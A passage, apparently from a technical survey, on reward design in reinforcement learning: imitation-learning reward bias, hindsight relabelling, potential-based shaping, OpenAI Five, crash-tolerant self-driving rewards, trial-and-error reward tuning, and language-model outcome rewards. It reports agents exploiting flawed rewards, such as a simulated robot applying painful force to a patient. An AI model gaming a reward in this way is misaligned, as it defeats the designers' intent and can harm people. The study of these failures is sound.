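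Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the positive case with two states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy goes back from the second state to the first once before going to the goal. The discriminator gives the backward move a reward near 0, because the expert never makes it. The forward move has a reward of 0.30 and the move into the goal has a reward of 0.48, both calculated with base-10 logarithms. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour has a return of 1.06, because the detour receives the forward reward twice. With these rewards, the expert's route is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

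The negative formula causes the opposite problem. The third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so its early rewards are mostly negative. The agent often learns to end the episode quickly before it has learned to imitate anything.

A test on Hopper showed how strong the positive bias can be. The researchers fixed D at 0.5 for every move, so the agent got the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and better than a program that directly copied the expert's recorded actions. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned from its demonstrations.

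The remedy is to give the end of an episode a learned reward too. Kostrikov and colleagues add an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator scores it like any other. If the agent earns r_a per step in the absorbing state, ending the episode adds γr_a/(1 − γ) to the last reward. They also tried adding this sum directly, but training was much less stable than when the agent learned the absorbing state's value through ordinary updates.

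The absorbing state's reward is high when the state is more typical of the expert, as when the expert finishes quickly and the agent is slow, and low when it is more typical of the agent, as when the agent keeps falling and the expert stays upright. In the example with two states, the expert's route spends two more steps in the absorbing state than the detour does. If the other rewards stay the same, r_a only has to exceed about 0.15 for the expert's route to earn more than the detour, and a discriminator that can't tell the expert from the agent (D = 0.5) would give 0.30. On Hopper with D fixed at 0.5, falling would earn as much as staying upright, so the agent would no longer get a bonus just for surviving.

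The researchers tested the remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied the demonstrations. With the always-positive reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. With the full method, including absorbing states, it learned quickly even though the human demonstrations were noisy.

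A larger comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), supports the diagnosis. Without absorbing states, the always-positive reward did much better in tasks where episodes can vary in length. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage. With absorbing states, the third formula did best with demonstrations from trained programs, and the always-positive one did best with human demonstrations.

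## Robot arms and a running humanoid: sparse against shaped rewards

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged but doesn't guarantee faster learning. Experiments with robots, games and planning problems give mixed results, partly because they differ in how easily the learner could reach the unshaped reward. One influential comparison came from work on a method that makes a sparse reward easier to learn from without adding a shaping reward.

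### Relabelling failures

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced HER, a training method that learns from missed goals, much as a hockey player who misses the net to the right still learns how to hit a net placed further right. It suits tasks with many possible goals, such as pushing a box to any chosen point on a table. The learner receives both the state and the goal as input. Its reward is −1 on each step where the goal is unmet and 0 otherwise.

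Suppose the goal is point A, but the box ends up at point B:

1. The program stores every move of the episode with goal A. All the rewards are −1.
2. It stores the same moves again with goal B and recalculates the rewards. The move that brought the box to B now has a reward of 0.
3. It trains the learner on moves drawn from both sets.

The relabelled moves are valid experience because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do. The learner must be off-policy, since it learns about reaching goal B from actions it chose for goal A. As the agent improves, it reaches harder places, so the relabelled goals get harder too.

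Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried HER on a string of n bits. Each move flips one bit, and the agent has n moves to produce a given target string. With 50 bits there are about 1.1 quadrillion strings, so an untrained agent almost always receives −1, and an exploration bonus can't get it to visit them all. DQN solved the task for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it.

*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extended relabelling to policy gradient methods. At 16 bits, its method needed slightly less experience than DQN with HER, and neither policy gradients nor DQN learned anything without hindsight. Plain DQN failed even at 8 bits in this paper, so the 13-bit limit probably depends on details of the set-up.

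The main tests used a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. Its three tasks were to push a box to a target, hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and pick up a box and hold it at a target in the air. DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous movements, failed all three on its own. Adding a count-based exploration bonus brought some progress only in sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. The best version relabelled each move with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same episode. On a physical arm, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with small errors added to the observed positions.

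HER can only relabel an episode with a goal that the object reached, so if the gripper never lifts the box, no relabelled goal is in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore started half the pick-and-place episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found that including some goals on the table also worked. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out these starts, and HER then failed every time on one task, apparently pick-and-place.

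### Distance rewards that failed

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the sparse reward with rewards based on the object's distance from the goal. Writing d for the distance before a move and d′ for the distance after it, the formula was

r = λdᵖ − d′ᵖ

The formula penalizes the remaining distance when λ = 0 and rewards progress when λ = 1. The exponent p sets whether it uses plain or squared distances.

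The arm failed all three tasks with every version of the shaped reward, with or without HER. Rescaling or capping the distances didn't help, nor did a reward for moving the gripper towards the object. Without HER, the sparse reward had failed too, so the shaped rewards did worse than the sparse one only when combined with HER.

The researchers suggest two reasons. The first is that a policy can keep the total distance smaller and still fail. Suppose one policy quickly pushes the box from 20 cm to 8 cm from the goal and leaves it there for 50 steps, for a total of 400 cm. Another leaves the box at 20 cm for 25 steps and then puts it exactly on the goal, for a total of 500 cm. Only the second succeeds, because the box must end within 7 cm of the goal, but the first has the higher return. A perfect policy would do well on both measures, but a learner may settle on the first policy before it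 finds a perfect one.

The other reason is that the distance reward penalizes clumsy attempts. An untrained arm often pushes the box the wrong way, which lowers the return under the distance reward but not under the sparse reward, which is −1 anyway. In some experiments with the distance reward, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

The version with λ = 1 looks like potential-based shaping, but it replaced the task's reward instead of adding to it, so the 1999 theorem gives no protection. With p = 1, the discounted sum of the progress rewards over a long episode is

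d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The starting distance d₀ is fixed, so the agent maximises its return by minimising the discounted sum of the later distances. The version with λ = 0 has the same optimal policy.

These results don't show that shaping fails on robot arms in general. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that successful shaped rewards for such tasks are usually more complicated, such as a brick-stacking reward with five carefully weighted terms. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, asked for the same comparison on a task where shaping was known to work. That would have helped show whether HER and shaping interfere with each other or whether these particular rewards were poor.

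*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared dense and sparse rewards on simulated and real arms. Agents with dense rewards learned faster, but agents with a sparse reward of −1 per step until they reached the goal ended up with better policies, even when the researchers scored both by the dense reward. With the sparse reward, four real robots learned reaching tasks from camera images within two to three hours. This worked only if the untrained policy reached the goal often enough. A robot can do that by chance when it only has to reach for something, but not when it has to stack bricks.

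### A running humanoid

Unlike the experiments above, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared a potential-based reward with the same reward in its ordinary form. A simulated humanoid learned with PPO to run at commanded speeds by controlling its ten leg joints.

The baseline reward favoured matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and penalised jerky movements, high motor forces and falls. The researchers then added three common shaping terms, for keeping the body upright, its height at 0.6 metres, and the legs straight and symmetrical. In the direct version, the robot received each term's value R(s) at every step. In the potential-based version, R(s) served as the potential, so the robot received only the change in R(s) from one step to the next. Jeon and colleagues trained ten policies with each version and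 ten with the baseline alone, and compared them all by the baseline reward.

All three versions reached similar scores within 1,000 updates. Potential-based shaping was only slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. With the baseline policies, the humanoid tended to run with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected these problems.

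The two methods differed more when the weight of each term varied from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Potential-based shaping worked over most of this range. With large direct rewards, the robot concentrated on the shaping terms and ran worse. The reward for staying upright hurt performance most, since a runner has to lean and sway. Even at the tuned weights, the direct reward kept the average body height at 0.596 metres, close to the designer's guess of 0.6, while the potential-based version settled at 0.639.

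Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping formula, because including it made training unstable. The learner itself still used γ = 0.99, so they gave up the guarantee. The effect is small, as a rearrangement shows:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The term in brackets is the correct shaping reward, and the remaining term is a direct bonus equal to 1 percent of the potential. The reward for staying upright had a weight of 5 in the direct version and 1 in the potential-based version, so the part that could change the optimal policy was 500 times smaller in the potential-based version. This probably explains much of that version's tolerance to scaling.

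The small gain in speed is not very surprising, because the baseline already gave the robot useful feedback on every step. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about tasks with a reward the learner can't reach. It does support writing a dense shaping term as a potential, because that reduces the tuning the designer has to do.

### Good potentials with bad early signals

Jeon and colleagues ran into instability because a robot that acts 100 times per second barely moves between steps. Its potential therefore changes so little that discounting can give the shaping reward the wrong sign. Suppose the potential rises from 0.900 to 0.905. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900 = −0.004, so the robot is penalised for an improvement. For positive potentials, this happens whenever the improvement is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential, which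 here is about 1 percent of it. For negative potentials, a small step in the wrong direction earns a positive reward. The right policy still earns the highest total reward, but the learner needs time to discover that.

The initial value estimates can cause a similar problem, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* showed in 2025. Suppose every estimate in a Q-learner starts at Q₀. The first update moves an estimate towards r + F + γQ₀, so the estimate rises only if

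r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

Take a grid with γ = 0.95 and no reward until the goal. A correct move raises the potential from 0.50 to 0.54 and gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.013. Bumping into a wall leaves the potential at 0.50 and gives −0.025. The same two rewards have different effects on the first update:

| Initial estimate Q₀ | Reward needed for a rise | Estimate for the correct move | Estimate for the bump |
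|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Falls | Falls |
| 0 | 0 | Rises | Falls |
| −1 | −0.05 | Rises | Rises |

With Q₀ = 1, every move looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent keeps trying the others. With Q₀ = −1, the agent may try the bump first and then repeat it.

Even a perfect potential can't prevent slow learning when the initial value estimates are poorly chosen. One experiment on a 25 × 25 grid used the true optimal values V* as the potential. When the estimates started at 1 or −1, the agent hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took longer to settle. Starting just below 0 worked best (the paper prints 0.01, but its explanation only makes sense for −0.01).

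The proposed remedy is to add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to every shaping reward between such states. The right value is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the usual reward per step. In the example with Q₀ = 1, b is 0.05 and every potential falls by 1. The correct move now earns 0.063, which is above the 0.05 needed to raise its estimated value, while the bump earns 0.025, which is below it. Because potentials are equivalent to initial estimates in a table, lowering them by 1 has the same effect as starting the estimates at 0. With a neural network, changing the potentials is easier than changing the initial estimates.

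Multiplying the potential by a larger number can't replace the offset. It would also make the last move look worse, because the agent loses a larger potential when it reaches the goal.

The offset has a similar weakness. If each step has a reward of −1 and Q₀ = 0, then b = 1 and every nonterminal potential falls by 20. Since terminal potentials stay at 0, any ending, including a timeout that the program treats as a true ending, brings a reward of nearly 20. Some agents on the grid kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out. With neural networks, the predicted offset did best on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The researchers didn't see the timeout problem there.

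### Planning problems

*Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards on nine kinds of planning problem, such as stacking blocks and routing vehicles. A plan should meet as many subgoals as possible, with ties going to the shorter plan. The researchers used PPO with the same network and settings throughout, trained three times with each method, and counted the training problems solved.

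| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Terminal reward plus a potential from a planning heuristic | 41.6% |
| Subgoals met at the end (terminal reward) | 40.4% |
| Change in subgoals met at each step | 39.5% |
| The same change, minus a penalty per step | 38.6% |
| Each new highest number of subgoals met | 32.6% |
| Relative change in subgoals met | 28.1% |

The potential raised the share of problems solved from 62.9 to 70.2 percent in Blocks and from 56.4 to 60.7 percent in Rovers, but did slightly worse than the terminal reward in Ferry and Miconic. It also often led to much longer plans. Shuhailo and colleagues designed a reward to rank plans correctly, but training with it solved 38.9 percent of problems, so a better ranking in theory didn't produce better learning.

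The terminal reward in this study is less sparse than the one in the corridor, because a failed attempt that meets three of five subgoals still earns 3. The learner can therefore improve before its first success. The close results in the second and third rows are expected because, without discounting, the changes in the number of subgoals met add up to the number met at the end minus the number met at the start. Both rewards therefore rank attempts from the same start identically.

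Shuhailo and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting. Their results show that common shaping rewards can fail to beat a terminal reward when the terminal reward already gives credit for partial success.

### When shaping saves experience

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) identifies one condition under which shaping provably reduces the experience a learner needs. The designer supplies a rough value Ṽ(s) for each state and a factor β such that the optimal value V*(s) is never more than βṼ(s). The learner explores with bonuses that shrink as it revisits a state. It uses Ṽ to make the bonuses smaller in unpromising states and caps its value estimate for each state at βṼ(s).

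The cap lets the learner rule out whole regions. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 0.9, and turning left earns nothing immediately and leads to a square with Ṽ = 0.5. If β = 1.5, turning left is worth at most 0.75, so the learner soon stops doing it and never explores what lies beyond. If β = 1.9, turning left could be worth 0.95, so the learner has to try it. The main term in the bound on the learner's losses depends on the number of states it can't rule out using Ṽ, rather than the total number of states.

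In simulations, the gain was large in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and one side is useless, but small in a single corridor, where exploration leads towards the goal anyway. Very inaccurate values slowed learning, especially in the corridors, where few paths lead to the goal.

The baseline learner in these comparisons already explores systematically. A weaker explorer may gain much more, as the Q-learner with a good potential did in the 20-cell corridor. The theoretical bounds are for a learner that uses Ṽ in its bonuses and caps, so they don't automatically apply to one that only adds a shaping reward.

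### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, one of the largest successes with shaping, used a reward without the 1999 guarantee. The program plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 actions per hero. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions 2–0 in matches limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward as "modeled loosely" on potential-based shaping. Team members set the amounts at the start from their knowledge of the game and made only small changes later. Each hero got 5 for a win and −1 for dying. Other rewards ranged from 0.002 for a point of experience to 6 for destroying a barracks. Every amount except the reward for winning shrank as the game went on.

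The reward for health works like a potential, because losing health cancels the reward for regaining it. A hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold, so that reward does not work like a potential. At 0.006 per unit, 833 gold early in the game earned a hero as much reward as winning. Berner and colleagues reduced the risk of such distortions by subtracting the enemies' average reward from each hero's reward. If both teams collect gold equally fast, neither gains net reward from it.

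They also tried a smaller training run with a reward only for winning or losing. It reached a skill rating of 155, above the 100 or so of a hand-written program but far below the 254 of the version that beat the champions. It needed much more experience than a comparable run with shaping. The two runs differed in discount factor as well as in shaping.

The win-only run could learn because OpenAI Five trains mostly against its current self. One side wins each game, so even an untrained program wins about half the time and receives the terminal reward. The shaping rewards mainly made it easier to identify which of the program's thousands of actions had affected the result.

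Some parts of the game were still hard to discover. Roshan, a powerful monster, killed the untrained heroes so reliably that they learned to stay away, and they kept avoiding it after they had become strong enough to win. Berner and colleagues fixed this by randomizing Roshan's health in each training game, without adding another bonus. Roshan was sometimes weak enough for even untrained heroes to kill, so they could experience the benefits of beating it.

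## Self-driving cars: checking a reward before training

In most of the earlier cases, people found the fault in a reward only after training a learner and watching it ride in circles or avoid touching the box. A designer can find some faults before training by calculating on paper the total reward for a few imagined episodes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications, including every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They tried to reconstruct the whole reward for ten of the 19, mostly by writing to the authors. Only one of those ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

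### Eight checks

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 included shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Two trips that people and the reward rank in opposite orders | 7 of the 9 rewards tested failed |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving earns the same as staying parked | All 9 allowed far more crashes than human drivers have |
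| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that the reward encourages | One case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the reward leaves out, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | One outcome counted twice, as when a crash penalty and a repair bill both cover the same dent | No count |
| Trial and error | A reward adjusted until the learner did well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
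| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails one of the first four checks has a flaw. The other four are warnings that it may have one.

To check for a loophole, the designer takes an episode with the bad behaviour, removes only that behaviour and compares the two returns. If the original earns more, the reward has a loophole. The same kind of comparison can expose a badly measured outcome. Suppose a taxi's reward is proportional to the fraction of the route it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway then earns as much as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

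### Keeping hints out of the task

The 13 shaped rewards encouraged behaviour such as staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. These often go with good driving, but exceptions are easy to think of. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

A penalty for using fuel might also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues answer that fuel is a real cost. If the weights are right, a policy that trades fuel against safety to raise its return is a better compromise between two things people want. Giving up safety to stay in the centre of the lane does not gain anything people value.

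Mixing the two kinds of reward also makes results hard to interpret. If a trained car crashes often, it may have failed to learn what the reward encourages, or the reward may encourage driving that leads to crashes. Eight of the ten rewards that the researchers studied in detail included shaping. None of the eight papers behind those rewards separated the shaping from the task's own reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only three reported the return.

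Knox and colleagues recommend writing down the task's reward first, adding any shaping separately, preferably with a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping, and reporting both returns. Whether a term belongs to the task's reward or the shaping is partly a matter of judgement. For example, one paper rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free, which is required by law in some US states but is only a hint in others.

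### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, the researchers compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car. They left out one of the ten rewards because a collision appears to be impossible in its task. Of the other nine, seven gave the crashing car a higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter.

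The crash penalties were tiny compared with the rewards for moving. CIRL, a driving system from 2018, received a reward ten times a second, equal to its speed in kilometres per hour. At 60 km/h, less than a fifth of a second of driving offset the 100-point penalty for hitting another vehicle.

A car trained on such a reward won't necessarily seek out crashes. A crash ends the episode, so a car that can finish safely earns about twice as much by doing so. But when the car can't drive safely, for example because the policy is still poor or the road is icy, it should stay where it is, and the reward wrongly favors driving.

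### How many crashes a reward allows

The third check puts a number on this. Suppose a completed trip pays 10, a crash costs 90 and staying parked pays 0. A policy that crashes in one trip out of ten earns

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

on average, the same as staying parked. Knox and colleagues call this the *indifference point*. At any lower crash rate, driving earns more than parking, so under this reward a car that crashes in one trip out of 20 should be on the road. In general, if S, I and C are the returns for a successful trip, an idle car and a crash, the crash rate at the indifference point is

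q = (S − I)/(S − C)

The table shows four of the published rewards. The first comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. LeTS-Drive steers through crowds, and the intersection system learns to turn across traffic.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip | Crash rate at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: a certain crash beats parking |
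| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None: a certain crash beats parking |
| Intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 17% |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 3.8% |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but its formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the final result.)

The return for staying parked matters as much as the crash penalty. The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 per step, so a car that waits until the 20-second limit loses 1 point. The designers also used a 60-second limit for intersections with a blocked view, where a car that waits the full time loses 3 points. If nothing else changes, the crash rate at which driving and waiting have the same return rises from 17 to 35 percent. The per-step penalty is meant to save time, but it also makes driving score higher than waiting at higher crash rates.

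To compare these rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted the crash rates to distances per collision. LeTS-Drive's trips are about 40 metres long, so its reward favours driving if the car covers more than about 1 km per collision. The distance for the intersection reward is 0.11 km. As a low standard for people, they estimated the collision rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States by multiplying that age group's rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drivers. The comparison is rough, because the human figures include only collisions reported to the police and a crowded crossing is harder than an average road. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

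The calculation also leaves out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. CIRL used a discount factor of 0.9 with ten steps per second, so a crash five seconds ahead counted for half a percent of its penalty. Knox lists discounting as a separate source of misaligned rewards in a lecture called *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*.

More recent driving rewards have similar proportions. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and −50 for a collision, so on these two terms alone, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked unless the car crashes on more than two-thirds of trips. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, which puts the threshold at 63 percent.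 Both rewards also have per-step terms, and methods for safe driving may limit risk outside the reward, so these figures don't describe how the trained cars behave. In *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the car gets 1.5 per unit of progress and loses 5 in a collision. If the unit is a metre, less than four metres of progress outweighs a collision.

### Choosing the penalty

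The same formula can be used in reverse. If parking pays 0 and a completed trip pays S, the penalty K that makes q the highest acceptable crash rate is

K = S(1 − q)/q

Suppose trips are 10 km long and the designer will accept at most one crash per 100,000 km. Then q is 1 in 10,000, and with S = 10 the penalty has to be 99,990 instead of 90.

Another way to set the weights is to express every outcome in money. Knox and colleagues point out that US government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. In 2020 the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a trip is worth $10 to the passenger, a reward in dollars would favour driving only if fewer than about one trip in 1.16 million ended in a death.

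A penalty of 99,990 causes problems both early and late in training. A beginner that crashes in half its trips has an average return of about −50,000 and learns to stay parked, much as the corridor learner quit to avoid the step costs. Once the car drives well, crashes are too rare to give the learner much information. At one crash in 10,000 trips, nine out of ten batches of 1,000 trips contain no crash. The returns in those batches differ only in things like speed and comfort, so the updates may favour faster and riskier driving. When a crash does occur, its penalty far outweighs the other differences in return. The standard deviation of the return is about 1,000, so the learner needs roughly a million trips to measure its average return to within 1 point.

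Knox and colleagues discuss the first problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually. The formula shows how fast the penalty can rise. While the car crashes on half its trips, driving is still better than parking for any penalty below 10. At a crash rate of 10 percent the limit is 90, and at 1 percent it is 990. The task's own reward keeps the full penalty throughout. The smaller penalty is a temporary shaping reward, and the original optimum returns once that penalty reaches its full value.

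For the second problem, a designer can penalize danger before a crash. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a risk term that depends on how close other vehicles and obstacles are and how they are moving. Close calls are much more common than crashes, so the learner gets feedback far more often. But keeping a distance is a way of driving, not an outcome, so this term needs the first check too. One safe version would use −K times the estimated chance of a crash as a potential.

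### A reward tuned to one learner

In all eight papers in the trial-and-error row, the designers wrote a reward as a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found the same habit more widely in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, where 92 percent of the 24 experts they surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward. The researchers suspected that this could *overfit* a reward to a learning algorithm, so that it works well with that algorithm and badly with others.

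They tested this on Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks, so it has to go back and forth between food and water. A reward for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The reward that matches the score is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

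Booth and colleagues trained Q-learners on 5,196 rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by the true score. They then changed the discount factor (γ) or the step size and ranked them again. The rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward produced a total score of about 94,000 over training with γ = 0.8 but only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99.

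They also compared four algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards. Agreement between the algorithms' rankings of the rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward worked well with DDQN, a variant of DQN, but agents trained on it with the policy gradient method A2C almost never managed to eat. For both A2C and PPO, the best reward was the plain one that matches the score.

These results show that a reward can suit one learner but not another, though the very low agreement may exaggerate how often this matters. A different discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so some of the disagreement is unrelated to how the learner works. Many rewards may also have produced similar scores, in which case chance largely determined their order.

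### How practitioners write rewards

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, spend an hour on the same task. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten whose agents performed best earned a bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward, but 97 percent of the participants added shaping.

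Only 47 percent of participants ended up with a reward that made the right policy optimal wherever the food and water were. One participant's reward was −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 1 for being neither, and 0.5 for being only one. This works if the food is 3 steps from the water but not if it is 9 steps away. An agent that stays at the water gets 0.5 per step. If it goes to eat, it gets an extra 0.5 per step for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, a gain of about 5. It then walks back hungry and thirsty, getting 0.55 less per step than if it had stayed at the water. That loss is 1.65 over 3 steps but about 5 over 9 steps, which cancels the gain. At 9 steps, the agent also gets thirsty before reaching the food on about six trips in ten, so it does better to stay at the water.

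The participants' comments suggest how such mistakes arise. Of the participants, 83 percent ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. A ranking of states ignores how long the agent can stay in each one, which the designers of the bicycle's reward also overlooked.

The researchers also report that 68 percent of the participants they could assess had overfitted their rewards, meaning that an earlier attempt did clearly better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is less convincing because "clearly better" meant a difference of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or an average of 4 steps out of 200 per episode. With several rewards and three algorithms to compare, some differences of that size could easily arise by chance. Booth and colleagues also note that they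 studied only one task.

### What to do about trial and error

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. The first defines the task and stays fixed, and researchers use it to compare results. The second is a setting of the learning algorithm, like the step size, and researchers can tune it freely.

Practitioners can reasonably defend tuning the training reward by trial and error, since it is often the only practical method. Nobody can calculate in advance how a neural network will respond to a reward, and nobody has written down everything that matters in driving. Knox and colleagues don't claim to have done so, and they accept trial and error for this purpose. They also accept it when a trained policy's behaviour shows the designer that the task's definition was wrong. But this doesn't justify adjusting the definition of success to suit the learner. Keeping a separate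 score adds almost no work to training, and the calculation for the parked car takes a few minutes.

Other work assumes that the designer will make mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, so the agent can act cautiously in new ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) searches for test scenes that expose flaws in the reward. The car crashed in one such scene, a nearly empty road with two other cars, which simpler measures had rated as easy.

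Some newer tools make parts of these checks routine. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the second check into a score by measuring how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. A sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), moves from tuning rewards to learning them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from stated objectives, removes redundant terms and sets the weights by asking people which outcomes they prefer. All three depend on people's answers reflecting what they really want.

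### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do the trial and error. The model writes the reward as a program, a learner trains on it, and the model revises the program after receiving the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems on simulated robots. In one example, a system called Eureka produced eight rewards for pressing a button, all of which passed its error checks. After a million training steps with each, the best policy succeeded 89 percent of the time and the worst never did. Such differences are hard to predict without training, which supports the case for trying rewards out.

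Some of these systems also screen rewards before training. CARD keeps episodes from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. This is the second check again, using recorded episodes instead of imagined ones. More elaborate search procedures mostly didn't help. Of 30 design choices tested, only four clearly improved results, including judging each reward by whether the trained policy succeeded at the task.

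Most of the systems compare rewards using a benchmark's score, which the language model can't change. This follows the advice to define the reward twice, but it works only if the score rewards the intended behavior. On a set of tasks for simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75 percent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but two of the researchers rated videos of them and judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. This test needs no trained policies, so it could have been run before training.

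In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The trained policy scored well on the benchmark's main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

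## Language models trained on problems they never solve

Designers can avoid most of the faults of hand-written rewards by rewarding only a correct result. Developers often use such an *outcome reward* to train language models on mathematics or programming. A program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so there are no weights to balance and no intermediate rewards for the model to collect repeatedly without solving the problem. But an outcome reward is sparse, and a model that never solves a problem learns as little from it as the learner that never reached the end of the corridor.

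For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and a rollout is one complete answer. The model starts with a policy learned from a vast amount of text, so it can already solve many problems, but not all. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, failed all 32 attempts at more than half of the problems in one common training set.

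### Comparing answers to the same problem

The dominant training method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a policy gradient method from 2024. It gets its baseline from several attempts at the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, for example eight.
2. The checking program scores each answer 0 or 1.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each score to get the answer's advantage.
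4. The update applies this advantage to every token of the answer.

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean score is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls both kinds of group *silent*. How often they occur depends on the model's success rate on the problem:

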